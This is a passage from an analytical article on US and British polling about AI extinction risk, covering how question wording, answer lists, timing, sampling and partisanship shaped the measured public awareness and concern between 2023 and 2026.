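The Observatory wants these numbers to rise. It describes itself as an advocate for reducing existential threats and calls it "imperative" to educate the public about the risks of AI, in a summary of Georgiadis's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, the study behind the first figure. It also decides when to run the survey, which vague answers count as AI and when to publish. It ran the latest survey after months of frightening news about AI agents, so the 34 percent may turn out to be a peak.

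There is little sign that the Observatory has slanted the results, though. It published its coding rule, offered to share the data, and twice wrote that its headline figure isn't very meaningful by itself, because some participants don't take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves. The Observatory's main activity is warning the public, so it has an obvious reason to credit warnings for rises in awareness, but it attributes them mainly to other things.

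The choice of participants is probably a bigger problem than the choice of pollster. The Observatory describes no weighting, so its figures apply only to a few hundred adults on Prolific, although its headlines refer to "the US public". If those adults have taken up chatbots faster than other Americans, the series would overstate both the share of Americans who name AI and the rise in that share.

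### What a list does to the answers

Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, ran a larger survey of the same kind in Britain. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, it asked 1,452 adults on Prolific to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It sorted the answers with a language model, checked the sorting by hand, and weighted the results to match the adult population, including by vote at the 2024 election. It estimates that 9 percent of British adults would name AI, about as many as would name natural disasters such as storms and earthquakes. Far more would name climate change (58 percent), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42 percent) or pandemics (37 percent).

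YouGov had found 17 percent in the same country a year earlier. Some of the gap may reflect a real change, if people had forgotten the CAIS statement by the later poll, but most of it is probably because YouGov's list reminded people of AI. Rethink Priorities also suggests that some people think of AI but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and that seeing it on a list reassures them that the answer is acceptable. Either way, an open-ended question measures how many people name AI without prompting, rather than how many accept the idea when they see it listed. Pioneer warnings that people noticed and remembered should show up in the open-ended answers.

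Offering a list of causes doesn't raise every figure. Climate change was named by 58 percent of respondents without a list and chosen by 38 percent with one. Nearly everyone in the Rethink survey, which had no list, gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents could stop earlier. The percentages in YouGov's January 2022 tables add up to 203, which works out to an average of 2.4 causes among people who chose any. The extra answers per person should raise every figure in the Rethink survey, but its figure for AI was still lower than YouGov's.

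In the United States, by contrast, the open question produced the higher figure. AI was chosen by 16 percent from YouGov's list in August 2025 and named by 24 percent in response to the Observatory's open question four months later. The 8-point gap exceeds its margin of error of about 6 points. News in those four months may have contributed, including the statement on superintelligence that Hinton and Bengio signed in October. The longer answers may also have contributed, although they didn't raise AI's share in Britain. The most likely explanation is that the Observatory's participants connect AI with extinction more readily than other Americans do. If so, 34 percent is too high an estimate for the country, even if the rise since December 2025 is real.

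Figures from other questions vary even more. In April 2023, shortly before Hinton's exit, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list. It estimates that 4 percent of US adults would choose AI and 42 percent nuclear war. In December 2025, 75 percent of Britons told YouGov they were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity.

Another drawback of asking for three causes is that whether people name AI depends on what else they fear. Differences between parties suggest this. In Britain in January 2022, 10 percent of Conservative voters and 6 percent of Labour voters chose AI, while Labour voters were twice as likely as Conservative voters to choose climate change. In the United States in August 2025, 18 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats chose AI, while 12 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats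 chose climate change. Rethink's British survey found that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto had not raised the subject. Rethink suggests that people who don't worry about climate change can use that answer for another cause, which also fits the results of the other two polls.

Crowding out of this kind can't explain the British rise to 17 percent, because climate change lost only 3 points over the same months. But it can make the Observatory's count miss people who know about the risk. Someone who believes Hinton's warning but thinks three other dangers are more likely counts as unaware. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* made this objection, and the post's author replied that few people have three other serious worries about extinction. Yet in Rethink's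 British survey, 75 percent named war or weapons of mass destruction, 65 percent named climate change or another environmental problem, and 37 percent named pandemics.

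## Concern: repeated polls before and after the warnings

Few people name AI when pollsters ask what might end humanity, but many more say they are worried about it when pollsters mention it. The longest record of that worry comes from the United States, where YouGov has repeatedly asked people since the spring of 2023 how concerned they are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

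The question's wording makes any single figure hard to interpret. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly not end humanity might answer "not at all concerned" because the risk is so small, or "very concerned" because the outcome would be terrible. This ambiguity affects changes over time less.

### YouGov's readings since April 2023

YouGov first asked the question on 3 April 2023 (YouGov, 2023), repeated it in a redesigned poll later that week, and asked it again in November (YouGov, 2023). Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives the result for late 2024, YouGov (2025) gives two results from 2025, and YouGov (2026) gives one from spring 2026. The table shows percentages, with a dash where the article reporting the poll has no figure.

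| Date | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total | Not sure | People asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 19 | 27 | 46 | 13 | 20,810 adults |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 18 | 28 | 46 | – | 1,000 adult citizens |
| 20 November 2023 | 18 | 25 | 43 | 11 | 1,989 adults |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | – | – | 36 | – | 1,110 adults |
| March 2025 | – | – | 37 | – | – |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 16 | 27 | 43 | – | 1,112 adult citizens |
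| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 18 | 27 | 45 | 18 | 1,099 adult citizens |

The first poll came days after the pause letter and four weeks before the news that Hinton had left Google. No later total in the table is higher, although the CAIS statement, Hinton's Nobel speech and the 2025 statement on superintelligence all followed that poll. If those warnings made more Americans worried about extinction, either the increase had faded by the next YouGov poll or something else had offset it.

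The share who are very concerned about extinction has moved even less than the total, staying between 16 and 19 percent in all five readings that report it. In the 2026 survey, three years after Hinton left Google, YouGov also asked about fifteen other worries about AI, giving each person a random ten. The share who were very concerned ranged from 37 percent, for AI reinforcing society's biases, to 63 percent, for misleading deepfakes. Even the lowest of these figures was about twice the share who were very concerned about extinction.

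### Which changes exceed sampling error

The usual formula for the margin of error gives too small a figure for these polls, because weighting adds error of its own. One respondent whose answers count five times over tells the pollster less than five separate respondents would. If the weights average 1 and have a standard deviation of *s*, the margin is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\times\sqrt{1+s^2}$$

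YouGov's weights in the 2026 poll ranged from 0.051 to 5.017, with a standard deviation of 0.809. The second square root is therefore 1.29, which raises the margin of error from 3.0 points to 3.8, the figure YouGov publishes. The next table uses the same factor for every poll and an assumed sample of about 1,100 people for YouGov's March 2025 poll.

| From | To | Change in total | Margin on the change |
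|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | November 2023 | −3 | ±2.9 |
| November 2023 | December 2024 | −7 | ±4.6 |
| December 2024 | March 2025 | +1 | ±5.2 |
| March 2025 | June 2025 | +6 | ±5.2 |
| June 2025 | April 2026 | +2 | ±5.3 |
| December 2024 | April 2026 | +9 | ±5.2 |
| 3 April 2023 | April 2026 | −1 | ±3.9 |

The fall to 36 percent in late 2024 and the recovery by 2026 are both too large to be sampling error. The fall between April and November 2023 is about the size of its margin of error, and each total could also be off by a point because it adds two rounded percentages. The rise in the spring of 2025 is only slightly larger than its margin of error. Over the full three years there is no detectable change, and the true difference could be anything from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 3.

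The comparison between April and November 2023 is the most useful for judging the warnings because it spans Hinton's exit from Google, the CAIS statement and the *60 Minutes* interview. The 95 percent range for the change in concern runs from a fall of about 6 points to almost exactly zero, so a lasting rise of even 2 or 3 points is unlikely. There is no YouGov reading between 11 April and 20 November, so concern could have jumped in June and subsided by the autumn.

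Later changes in concern don't match the dates of the warnings either. The lowest reading came about seven weeks after Hinton won the Nobel Prize, which should have made him more credible. The next lowest came a few months after he gave his 10 to 20 percent estimate on the BBC. Concern then rose between March and June 2025, when no pioneer issued a warning on the scale of those listed earlier. The statement on superintelligence came between the June 2025 and April 2026 readings, which differ by 2 points.

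The YouGov polls give little support to the idea that, without the warnings, concern would have fallen as people got used to chatbots. In April 2023, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them. In late 2024, according to Nanji, 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, a higher share than in the whole sample. These comparisons don't show that using chatbots makes people worry, because young adults were the most concerned and probably also use chatbots more. But if familiarity were strongly reassuring, one would expect frequent users to be less concerned than people who never used the tools, and they were more concerned.

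### People who weren't sure

The share of Americans who were unsure rose from 13 percent in 2023 to 18 percent in 2026, which is more than the margin of error for the change, about 3 points. This affects the comparison, because somebody who moves from "somewhat concerned" to "not sure" lowers the share who are concerned without having become any calmer. One remedy is to leave out the unsure and calculate the concerned share among people who gave a definite answer.

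| Date | Concerned | Not concerned | Concerned, as a share of definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46 | 40 | 53 |
| 20 November 2023 | 43 | 47 | 48 |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 45 | 38 | 54 |

On this measure the 2026 reading is one point higher than the first, so whether any later reading exceeds April 2023's depends on how one treats unsure respondents. But the difference is far too small to count as a rise, because its margin of error is more than 4 points.

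Counting only people who had an opinion makes more difference to the November 2023 result. The fall in concern since April grows from a borderline 3 points to nearly 6, with a margin of error of about 3. Over those seven months, which included the most famous warnings, people who had an opinion became less concerned about extinction, and the share who said they were not concerned rose from 40 to 47 percent.

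Leaving out people who were unsure assumes that they would have divided the same way as everyone else, which they might not have. Many of them may not have thought about AI, and if so, it seems odd to count half of them as concerned. The original totals count them all as unconcerned, which is probably closer to the ordinary meaning of the word. By either method, concern was about the same in April 2026 as in April 2023.

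### Who answered, and what came before the question

Some of YouGov's polls covered all US adults and others only adult citizens. This difference is unlikely to matter, because more than nine in ten American adults are citizens. Even if non-citizens' answers differed from citizens' by 10 points, the total would shift by less than 1 point.

The order of the questions is a more serious problem. In the poll of 3 April 2023, YouGov asked about concern only after asking how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence and whether people supported a six-month pause. In the pause question, they read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Everyone in YouGov's largest sample had therefore just read a summary of the pause letter, whether or not they had heard of it before, so the supposed "before" reading was taken immediately after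 a warning.

Critics pointed this out at the time, and YouGov redesigned the poll within days. It moved the pause question to the end and dropped the one about AI overtaking people. The new poll began by asking about the end of humanity from any cause and listed AI as one of nine possible causes. It also let people say that AI couldn't possibly end the human race. The 10 percent who said so weren't asked how concerned they were. The result was 46 percent again. Conjointly, another survey company, asked the same question and got similar results.

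YouGov took the match as a sign that the earlier questions had made little difference. That is probably right, but several simultaneous changes could have offset each other. Removing the pause letter and screening out people who thought AI could not cause extinction should both have lowered the figure, while opening with several questions about the end of humanity may have raised it.

The same poll shows how much naming a cause can affect people's answers. Before mentioning any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the human race ending at all, and 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned. When asked about specific causes, 46 percent were concerned that AI would end the human race, and 66 percent that nuclear weapons would. These answers are inconsistent, because a nuclear war that killed everyone would also end the human race. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction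 fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. A vivid cause seems to prompt worry that the general question doesn't. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that in a separate survey, 41 percent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, again lower than most of the figures for AI.

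AI came fifth among the nine causes. Nuclear weapons and world war each worried 66 percent of Americans, a pandemic 53 percent and climate change 52 percent. AI was a little ahead of an act of God, at 42 percent, and an asteroid, at 37 percent. A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. One in ten were concerned about all nine causes, so some people will say they are concerned about almost any catastrophe a pollster describes.

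In 2026 the question about extinction came last of the thirty that YouGov reports. People had already been asked about the harms described above, whether AI would become more intelligent than people or develop consciousness, and whether they would trust it with decisions about deadly force. If those questions made them more anxious, concern has fallen since 2023 and the poll doesn't show it. If the questions tired them or made extinction seem far-fetched compared with deepfakes, concern may have risen. The published results don't show whether either happened, and an effect of a few points in either direction would change the conclusion about the three-year trend.

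YouGov has no reading from before the pause letter, so the series can't show whether that first warning raised concern. The 46 percent might result from the letter, four months of ChatGPT, or decades of films about killer robots.

### Worry in April and June 2023

Rethink Priorities came closest to a proper before-and-after test of Hinton's exit and the CAIS statement. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2023) compares the group's surveys of American adults in mid-April and on 2 and 3 June, three days after the statement came out. Both asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects AI might have on them or on society. The share who worried at most "only a little bit" was 71 percent in April and 68 percent in June.

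The June survey had 2,407 usable respondents from Prolific, the same opt-in panel that the Existential Risk Observatory uses. To adjust for differences between the panel and the population, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how answers vary with traits such as age, income, education, party and state, then applied those estimates to the population's actual make-up. They advertised the survey only as a survey of current attitudes, to avoid attracting people with a special interest in AI.

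The table gives the estimated distributions in percent. The second and fourth rows follow by subtraction from the published figures.

| Worry in daily life | Mid-April 2023 | 2–3 June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27 | 24 |
| Only a little bit | 44 | 44 |
| A fair amount | 21 | 24 |
| More than that | 8 | 8 |

Jamie E and David_Moss sum up the change with a measure called the probability of superiority. Imagine picking one American at random in April and another at random in June. The measure is the chance that the June person worries more, with a tie counting as half:

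$$\frac{\text{pairs in which June is higher}+\tfrac{1}{2}\times\text{tied pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A value of 50 percent means that neither group tends to worry more. The rounded figures in the table are enough to work it out. The June person is higher if they answered "only a little bit" and the April person "not at all", and so on up the scale:

$$0.44\times0.27+0.24\times0.71+0.08\times0.92\approx0.36$$

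The two people give the same answer in about 32 percent of pairs. The April person worries more in another 32 percent, and the other person worries more in 36 percent. Adding half of the ties to the 36 percent gives the published estimate of 52 percent. If ten people in every hundred had moved from "not at all" to "a fair amount", the estimate would have been about 57 percent.

A value of 52 percent is therefore a very small shift, and the researchers' range of uncertainty also allows for no meaningful change or even a slight fall in worry. The survey was well timed to detect an effect of the warnings, as was YouGov's British poll on the causes of extinction. If the warnings had alarmed a large part of the public, the survey should have picked up some of that alarm.

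However, the question is about everyday worry, and many people accept that a danger is serious without thinking about it from day to day, as most of us do with nuclear war. In the same June survey, 59 percent agreed with the CAIS statement, so it was possible to endorse the warning and hardly worry. The question also doesn't mention extinction, so a person who had stopped worrying about plagiarised essays and started worrying about human survival could have given the same answer both times. The comparison makes a large jump in everyday anxiety about AI very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a temporary rise in concern about extinction specifically.

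### General unease about AI

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The trend in their answers looks quite different. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited in each year.

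| Year | All adults | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Unease rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and then stopped rising. For people aged 30 and over, McClain and Park place most of the increase in the first two years, and the table shows that nearly all of it came in the second year. The latest survey, in June 2026, reached 3,488 adults, so sampling error can't explain a jump of that size. This is the clearest increase in worry about AI in any American poll from this period. The timing is roughly right for the pioneers' warnings to have contributed, but a yearly survey can't separate their influence from ChatGPT's.

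Differences between age groups in 2023 are a good reason not to treat Pew's jump as a rise in fear of extinction. Americans aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, by 61 to 42 percent. But in YouGov's redesigned poll that April, adults under 30 were more likely than the oldest group to be concerned that AI would end humanity, by 60 to 30 percent. So older people's concern about AI doesn't seem to have been mainly about extinction.

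Gallup and Bentley University have also polled Americans repeatedly on whether AI does more harm than good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40 percent said it does more harm in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. YouGov's extinction series similarly fell after 2023 and then returned to about its starting level. Among adults under 30, the share in Gallup's poll who said AI does more harm rose from 30 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026.

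The resemblance suggests that answers about extinction partly reflect how people feel about AI in general. Answers to YouGov's other questions support this. The share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 40 percent in March 2025 and 47 percent in June, and was 46 percent in April 2026. Concern about extinction rose over the same period, from 36 to 45 percent, though most of the increase came after March. People who have come to dislike AI because of deepfakes or lost jobs may give gloomier answers to every question about it, including the one about extinction. A rise in YouGov's extinction figure would then be weak evidence that a warning about extinction had influenced people.

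### Opposite movements among liberals and conservatives

Overall concern about AI has been flat since 2023, but it has changed a lot within each party. According to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 46 percent in 2023 to 56 percent in 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 59 to 49 percent. Each group includes independents who lean towards that party. The largest change was among liberal Democrats, from 45 to 63 percent. The share fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans and hardly changed among moderates in either party.

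Concern about extinction has split along similar lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published by mid-September 2026, reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026. The share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent over the same period.

These two shares don't determine the national total, but they suggest that it may have passed 46 percent. If liberals are about a quarter of American adults, a 19-point rise among them adds nearly 5 points to the total. With everyone else unchanged, the total would be about 48 or 51 percent, depending on whether the rise is measured from the November or April 2023 poll. April 2026 is therefore the last time the 2023 record clearly stood.

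A warning from Hinton or Bengio is unlikely to have produced this pattern by itself. The two scientists addressed everybody, and in 2023 liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned. More likely, attitudes to AI have become part of party politics. Pew Research Center notes that AI has become an issue in the midterm elections, with candidates arguing about data centres, regulation and jobs. The divide also came before the most dramatic news of 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face in July, because Pew completed its survey in June. But liberals may have heard the same warnings as conservatives and become more willing to believe them, perhaps because they trusted scientists more or the technology companies less.

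### The polls of September 2026

Pollsters asked many new questions about AI in September 2026, after the break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. In one of these polls, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The questions are too different to compare this figure directly with YouGov's 45 percent from April. It is easier to worry that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it will cause the end of the human race. Also, only about 2 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no definite answer, compared with 18 percent of YouGov's. Among people who did answer, the figures are about 74 and 54 percent, and some of the remaining gap may be a real increase.

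CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll taken from 16 September, the day of Hinton's briefing in Congress, to 18 September. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. The poll has no earlier results for comparison. CBS News also found that views of AI didn't closely follow age or party, which doesn't fit well with the party split in YouGov's extinction question. A few days later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) again found a wide gap between the parties, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

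Polls that repeated a question from earlier in the year found only small changes. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, ending on 20 September, in which 39 percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society. That was up from 36 percent in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March. If the August sample was about as large, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 4 points, so the rise could be sampling error. Most respondents (69 percent) said they had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. When the Quinnipiac University Poll repeated a question from March, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from the earlier result.

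## Stated probability and priority

Nearly half of Americans tell YouGov they are concerned that AI will end the human race, but that doesn't mean nearly half expect it to. People can worry about something they think is unlikely, or expect something without worrying about it, perhaps because it seems far off or they have accepted it.

In its redesigned poll of April 2023, YouGov asked how likely each cause of extinction was and how concerned people were about it. Sixty-two percent of Americans thought extinction by an act of God was at least somewhat likely, but only 42 percent were concerned about it, presumably because some religious people expect the end of the world without dreading it. For AI, 44 percent thought extinction likely and 46 percent were concerned, though these were not necessarily the same people. Sixty-two percent of adults under 30 were concerned about extinction from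 any cause, compared with 29 percent of those aged 65 and over. The age gap in perceived likelihood, however, narrowed as the period in question grew longer. Some older people apparently accept that humanity may end one day but don't worry about it.

Rethink Priorities found a similar separation in its survey that month. People's everyday worry about AI correlated more strongly with expecting net harm from AI than with expecting extinction.

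### How likely people say extinction is

The table compares the results from 2023 with two newer polls. YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for the news site Yahoo from 23 to 27 October 2025 (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025). The Argument, an American political magazine, reports its poll of 3,008 registered voters in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

| Date | Pollster | Outcome | Result |
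|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | AI ends the human race, with no time limit | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | AI causes extinction within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | AI causes extinction within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| June 2023 | Jamie E and David_Moss | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 15%, mean 26% |
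| October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | AI destroys humanity at some point in the future | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

Another figure makes the April 2023 results look even further apart. Jamie E and David_Moss later reported that, in Rethink's survey that month, an estimated 66 percent of Americans thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". They don't give the time horizon, but it was probably ten years rather than fifty. Over fifty years, 22 percent thought extinction at least moderately likely, which would leave only 12 percent for "slightly likely". That seems too few for the mildest answer that admits the possibility. Over ten years, 25 percent would be left. If the horizon was ten years, two-thirds of Americans ruled out extinction within a decade while 44 percent thought it at least somewhat likely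 eventually, and the same person could easily hold both views.

### Time limits

A longer period gives a catastrophe more chances to happen. If the risk in each year is *r*, and it stays the same, the probability of extinction within *T* years is

$$1-(1-r)^T$$

A risk of 0.2 percent a year amounts to 2 percent over ten years, about 10 percent over fifty, 14 percent between 2023 and 2100, and 86 percent over a thousand years. A person who believed this could truthfully answer "not at all likely" to a question about the next decade and "very likely" to one about the next thousand years.

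Few people do this calculation when they answer a poll, but their answers do depend on the period the question covers. When YouGov asked about extinction from any cause, 18 percent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely in the next decade and 51 percent in the next millennium. Questions that don't specify a period, like the one that produced the 44 percent, leave each person to choose one. Warnings about speed, such as Hinton's recent ones, might therefore change answers about the next ten years without changing answers about "some point in the future".

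### Percentages and the word "likely"

The June 2023 survey is the only one in the table that asked for a number. The most common answer was about 1 percent, and an estimated 13 percent of Americans would say there was no chance at all. Half would give a figure below 15 percent, but the mean was 26 percent. To see how this can happen, suppose ten people answered 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 45, 60 and 88 percent. The most common answer is 1, the median is 15 (halfway between the fifth and sixth answers), and the mean is 26. The three highest answers make up about three-quarters of the total. If the person at 88 dropped to 38, the mean would fall to 21, but the median would still be 15.

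A headline saying that the average American sees a 26 percent chance of extinction would be accurate but misleading, because most people gave a lower number. For this reason, Jamie E and David_Moss recommend showing the whole distribution. They also doubt that everyone who gives a percentage understands what it implies.

Suppose a pollster asked the same ten people whether extinction is "likely". Two would say yes if they all reserved the word for chances above 50 percent, and five would if they used it for chances of 20 percent or more. The pollster would report 20 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second, even though the people's beliefs were the same. That range covers most of the gap between The Argument's result and Yahoo's.

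Many people do seem to use "likely" loosely. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 70 percent thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to end humanity, 44 percent thought so of AI, 36 percent of a global inability to have children and 25 percent of an alien invasion. Those shares add up to 175 percent, so the average respondent thought nearly two of the four were at least somewhat likely. But humanity can end only once, so unless the causes overlap, no more than one can have a better-than-even chance of ending it. "Somewhat likely" must often have meant something closer to "I can imagine it". Most of the 44 percent for AI chose "somewhat likely", and only 17 percent of all respondents chose "very likely".

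The answer options also affect the results. Rethink's respondents could choose "slightly likely", which didn't count towards its 9 and 22 percent. On YouGov's scale, someone with the same faint suspicion might well have chosen "somewhat likely" and been counted as a believer. Asking whether something "could" happen makes it easier still to agree, since even someone who puts the chance at 1 percent can say yes. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), published between Hinton's exit from Google and the CAIS statement, reports the share who believed that AI could threaten civilisation.

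People might also understate their beliefs for fear of sounding unhinged. To check, Rethink Priorities asked its April respondents to guess what percentage of Americans would think extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18 percent and the median 13, compared with the 9 percent who said they thought so themselves. Some respondents may have attributed to others a fear of their own that they didn't want to admit, or they may have overestimated how frightened other people were.

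### The 53 percent of October 2025

The Yahoo/YouGov result is the highest in the table. Interviewing began the day after the release of the pioneers' statement on superintelligence, but there is no earlier reading to show whether the statement raised the result. People's other answers in the same survey are also a reason to be careful with it.

Just before the question about destruction, 47 percent said that AI would have a mostly negative effect on humanity. Since 53 percent thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, at least about 6 percent of the sample thought destruction likely but didn't expect a mostly negative effect. Destruction was one of five predictions in a list. Of the others, 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, so at least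 24 percent said both were likely. 60 percent thought AI was likely to help with problems such as curing cancer. People seem to have been willing to call almost any of these predictions likely, though they accepted destruction least often.

The published results also contain no "not sure" answers for these predictions. On the preceding question, about AI's effect on humanity, 13 percent were unsure. If the same share had answered "not sure" about the predictions, and would otherwise have split like everyone else, the 53 percent would have been about 46. That is close to YouGov's 44 percent from April 2023, so the two polls are compatible with no change in belief over two and a half years.

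Americans don't accept every alarming claim about AI. From 29 May to 1 June 2026, YouGov (2026) asked people whether they agreed with five statements about AI, without naming the speakers. Majorities agreed with four, two from Pope Leo XIV and two from the heads of Google and OpenAI. The fifth came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has argued for two decades that advanced AI would be lethal. Only 22 percent agreed with his claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, and 50 percent disagreed.

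That poll overlapped with The Argument's, in which 27 percent thought extinction from AI likely. The figures are closer than one might expect, given how much stronger Yudkowsky's claim is. Someone who expects people to build a superintelligence, and gives it a 60 percent chance of killing everyone, should call extinction likely and reject the statement that it would certainly kill everyone. But someone who thinks nobody will ever build a superintelligence can accept that statement and still expect humanity to be fine.

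### What changed in May 2023

None of these pollsters asked Americans the same question about likelihood both before and after the warnings of May 2023. Rethink came closest, with surveys in April and June, but in June it replaced the verbal scale for extinction with a percentage and changed the time horizon to 2100.

Comparing the two rounds would be misleading because the questions differed. In April, 66 percent thought extinction "not at all likely", and in June only 13 percent gave it no chance. But a person who answered "1 percent", the most common answer in June, would usually have accepted "not at all likely" too. The June question also covered seventy-seven years, while the April one probably covered ten. The drop therefore does not show that half the country changed its mind in the weeks when Hinton left Google and the CAIS statement appeared.

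The Sentience Institute, a research group studying attitudes towards artificial minds, found in its surveys that Americans expected more harm from AI in 2023 than in 2021. But harm covers more than extinction, and ChatGPT was released between the two surveys.

It isn't clear that a warning from Hinton should raise the public's estimates. The public's median in June 2023 was already 15 percent, the middle of his range of 10 to 20 percent, although the public's estimate covered a longer period. If every American had adopted 15 percent as their estimate, the median would have stayed the same and the mean would have fallen by 11 points.

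AI researchers as a group were less pessimistic than the public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered one question in a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Their answers have the same long tail as the public's. The question counted permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity as well as extinction, which should have raised their figures. Among people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject, the mean beforehand was 50.5 percent. A person who hears about the views of experts in general, rather than Hinton's in particular, might reasonably become less worried.

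### Agreement with the CAIS statement

In June 2023, Jamie E and David_Moss also showed people the CAIS statement. They estimate that 59 percent of American adults agreed with it, 26 percent disagreed and 12 percent were neutral. When they asked about support instead of agreement, 58 percent supported it and 22 percent opposed it.

Agreement with the CAIS statement is a separate measure from stated probability, because the statement is about what the world should do. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent can agree because they think even that risk deserves a global effort, while someone who puts it at 20 percent can disagree because they think nuclear war is worse. In Rethink's April survey, for example, the younger people were, the more likely they thought AI was to cause extinction, but in June the 18-to-24 age group disagreed with the statement more than any other.

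Rethink Priorities' follow-up survey, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, helps explain why. Researchers asked a new sample of respondents for their reasons and categorized the comments of the 31.2 percent who disagreed, roughly 330 people. A comment could fall into more than one category.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
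| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

About 11 percent of the whole sample gave the first reason and about 7 percent gave the second. Few people therefore explained their disagreement by rejecting outright the idea that AI could end humanity, although some of those who had other priorities may not have believed it either. Among younger people who disagreed, 43.3 percent said that other things mattered more, compared with 27.8 percent of older ones. Climate change came up often. Many young people seem to have accepted the danger from AI but objected to the priority given to it.

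Some of this opposition was to the wording. The signatories presumably compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war to show how serious they were, but many of the comments attacked that comparison. One person wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". These people might have agreed to a sentence that asked governments to reduce the risk without comparing it to anything.

The people who said "not yet" mostly treated it as a complete argument. One complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take down a text message. That was a fair criticism of Siri in 2023, but it doesn't show that preparation should wait. Rethink Priorities suggests that some people may also have assumed, for example, that there would be time to react later. AI systems have improved enormously since then, so this objection may have weakened more than the others, regardless of Hinton's warnings.

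### AI among voters' top issues

People can agree with the CAIS statement or support contingency plans without weighing AI against other issues. Pollsters get a stricter measure of priority by asking people to choose among issues. When The Argument asked voters to name their two top issues in the spring of 2026, 6 percent included AI.

That figure can be consistent with the 59 percent who agreed with the CAIS statement. The signatories wanted AI to rank with pandemics and nuclear war, and few voters would probably put either of those in their top two issues in 2026. Voters could therefore give AI the priority the signatories wanted and still rank it below prices and health care.

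The 6 percent figure comes from a single poll, so it can't show whether AI has moved up the list since the warnings began. The poll also predates the break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation. A later poll could easily give a higher number.

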